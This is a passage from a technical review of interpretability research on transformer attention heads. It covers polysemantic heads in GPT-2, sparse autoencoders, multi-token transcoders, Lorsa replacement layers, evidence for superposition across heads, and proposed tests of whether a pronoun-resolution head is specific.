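Since the first 64 entries of each d_i belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on, the lengths of these slices indicate which heads write the feature. The share of head k in feature i is

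h_ik = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_j ‖d_ij‖

where d_ik is the slice for head k. If a feature has a slice of length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and 0 for the rest, the shares are 57% and 43%.

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest shares and looked at the texts where they were active and the words they promoted. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. In the other 130, some of the ten were unrelated, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

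That figure depends heavily on one person's judgement of which features are related. Ten features may be too few to reveal a head's other functions, which would make 90% too low. But the inspector may also have missed a general pattern behind features that look unrelated, which would make it too high. This could easily happen with a head like the answer-selection head. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked heads with a single function, so the phrase "at least 90%" in their abstract is too strong.

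Kissane and colleagues checked one head without the autoencoder. The features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. They made a set of synthetic texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most damage on both sets. This is good evidence that the head has at least two jobs, but a similar check on a random sample of the 130 heads would have been a much better test of the overall figure.

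The survey also showed that heads with the same label can work differently. GPT-2 has two induction heads in layer 5, and the features for head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than head 5.5. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 scored 0.7 with one matching token. In ordinary text, shortening a longer match to a single token lowered the score of head 5.1 from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Two heads that look redundant on a standard test may therefore be useful in different situations.

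### Replacing the head as the unit

If most heads have several jobs, it may be better to study smaller units that can also extend across heads. The autoencoder's features are one candidate. Kissane and colleagues used them to analyse the position signal in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names, and found that the relevant features indicated whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the output of the attention layers containing the induction heads with the output those layers produce on very different sentences that kept only this relation to "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against removing the output entirely. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

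The autoencoders lose some information. Replacing a layer's real output with an autoencoder's approximation preserved between 76% and 99% of the performance GPT-2 would lose if that output were set to zero. The researchers sampled 30 features from each layer and could interpret about 80% of them. A larger limitation for studying anaphora is that an autoencoder works on the output of attention, so it can't show why a head attended to one noun and not another.

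*Multi-token transcoders*, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, developed at Anthropic, include the movement between tokens. Each feature has an encoder that detects something at the source position, an attention pattern that carries it to other positions, and a decoder that writes the result there. The attention pattern is a mixture of the patterns of the layer's real heads:

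A_f = Σ_h c_fh A_h

A_h is the attention pattern of head h, and the coefficients c_fh are specific to feature f. A feature for copying a name might have a coefficient of 0.7 for one induction head and 0.3 for another. Coefficients can also be negative.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. But since the patterns come from the original heads, transcoders don't explain how those patterns form. The team had also tried an earlier design that learned new attention patterns, but couldn't resolve difficulties in training it. They call all these results preliminary.

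He and colleagues did get a replacement layer to work. Their method, *low-rank sparse attention* or Lorsa, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small ones that each read and write along a single direction. The output of a small head at position i is one number,

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where A_ij is its attention weight and v_j is a single number computed at position j. Only the heads with the largest outputs count at each position.

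| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Among the Lorsa heads, He and colleagues found small versions of induction, successor and copy-suppression heads. They also found heads for arithmetic in Llama. In "36+62=", three heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. No single head identifies 36, but it is the only number to which all three respond.

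Lorsa needs eight times as many parameters as the original layer, and most of its heads are never active. He et al. had to let 64 or 128 heads share each QK circuit, so the heads aren't fully independent, and those in a group sometimes have no clear connection in meaning. In an automated test, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They scored higher in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and tied in the rest. A follow-up, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), starts training each group of Lorsa heads from the directions that one of the original heads actively uses.

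All three methods can split a function that is better understood as a whole. Luger and colleagues point out that copying and succession need many output directions, while each unit in these methods has only one. An induction head can copy any word, but Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate induction features for particular words, and Lorsa has separate heads for copying last names and abbreviations. Such a method might well divide a pronoun head into one unit for masculine antecedents, another for feminine ones and a third for plurals, although these units would all follow the same rule.

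### Evidence for superposition across heads

Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but in May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count as an example any behaviour that is hard to interpret in a single head but clear in a few heads together.

The evidence from replacement methods is weaker. Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of their transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the unrestricted version's accuracy. They took this as moderate support for superposition, but duplication could explain some of the increase. If two induction heads both copy "board", one feature that can mix heads can describe both, but the restricted version needs two features. Duplication less naturally explains their other finding, that the restricted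 features more often linked seemingly unrelated words.

He et al. report that about 25% of Lorsa's units are spread over several of the original heads. In one of their examples, a unit that copies "you" draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia-160M. Both are recognisable induction heads, so this too may be ordinary sharing.

Bushnaq and colleagues show more directly that a function can span several heads. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which can extend over all the heads in a layer. The training favours pieces that the model rarely needs, and it requires the model to keep working when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

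In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head that attended substantially to recent tokens. The OV circuits of these heads mostly read different information, so the heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but copy different things.

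The function is clearly spread over several heads, but one of them gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and is easy to recognise on its own as a previous-token head. So this isn't the example that Luger and colleagues are looking for, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't call it superposition. Superposition in real models is still plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### Testing whether a pronoun head is specific

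A more general mechanism could easily be mistaken for a pronoun head. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair of pieces, mostly in one head, that attends from verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to "it". In a well-chosen sentence, this would look like a head that tracks what "it" refers to. But the pair responds to the "it" in "it is raining" as well as the one in "it is mine", and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

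In another example, the model continues the prompt "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.586. Attention in the last layer carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and removing the piece that writes this information changed the model's top prediction to "his". However, the query and key pieces that direct this attention are active on almost every token, as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. An experimenter who tested only sentences like this could easily conclude that the model has a head for finding the antecedents of pronouns.

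Testing on ordinary text would reveal both mistakes, provided the test covers everything the head does and not just the pronouns. Kissane and colleagues ran such a test on a feature that predicts "board" when the current word was followed by "board" earlier in the text. They wrote a program that flags every place where this rule applies, and it flagged nearly all the places where the feature was strongly active. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the feature was inactive, and on inspection "board" wasn't a sensible prediction in any of them.

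A pronoun head would need a program that marks antecedents, with people checking a sample of its output. In a decoder, the rule would also have to specify whether the head acts at the pronoun or at the word before it. The next step would be to measure how much of the head's output comes from links between pronouns and antecedents. Attention weights would be misleading here because of sinks, but the length of the copied vectors would give a reasonable first estimate:

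share = Σ_pronoun links ‖A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j‖ / Σ_all links ‖A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j‖

Pronoun links could make up a small share of a head's total output even if the head looks like a specialist. Suppose that in a text of a million tokens with 40,000 pronouns, the head copies a vector of length 3 from the antecedent to each pronoun, and vectors with a total length of 0.5 to every other token. The pronoun links add up to 120,000 and the rest to 480,000, so the pronoun share is only 20%, although the head is six times as active on a pronoun as on any other token.

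Long vectors don't always affect the model's predictions, so the test would also need an intervention. McDougall and colleagues' experiment on copy suppression is a good template. An experimenter would keep only what the head copies from antecedents to pronouns, replace the rest of its output with averages, and measure how much of the head's effect on the predictions remains.

None of the studies that proposed the pronoun heads discussed earlier reports such a test, although someone may have run one elsewhere. Clark and colleagues came closest in one respect, because they scored BERT's head 5-4 on ordinary documents. But they scored it only on expressions with a marked antecedent, so the result can't show what the head does at other words. L13H6, the pronoun-interpretation head in Qwen3-1.7B, has so far been described only on sentences built from a few templates. If Kissane and colleagues'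 estimate is even roughly right for other models, the default assumption should be that both heads have other functions too.

Lin and Chanin's online version of HeadVis makes a first check fairly easy for the heads it covers, because it shows passages where a head attends strongly, whatever they are about. If most of these passages had nothing to do with pronouns, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the head is specific to pronoun resolution. The model might still resolve pronouns mainly through that head, if the head writes this information in a direction it uses for nothing else.
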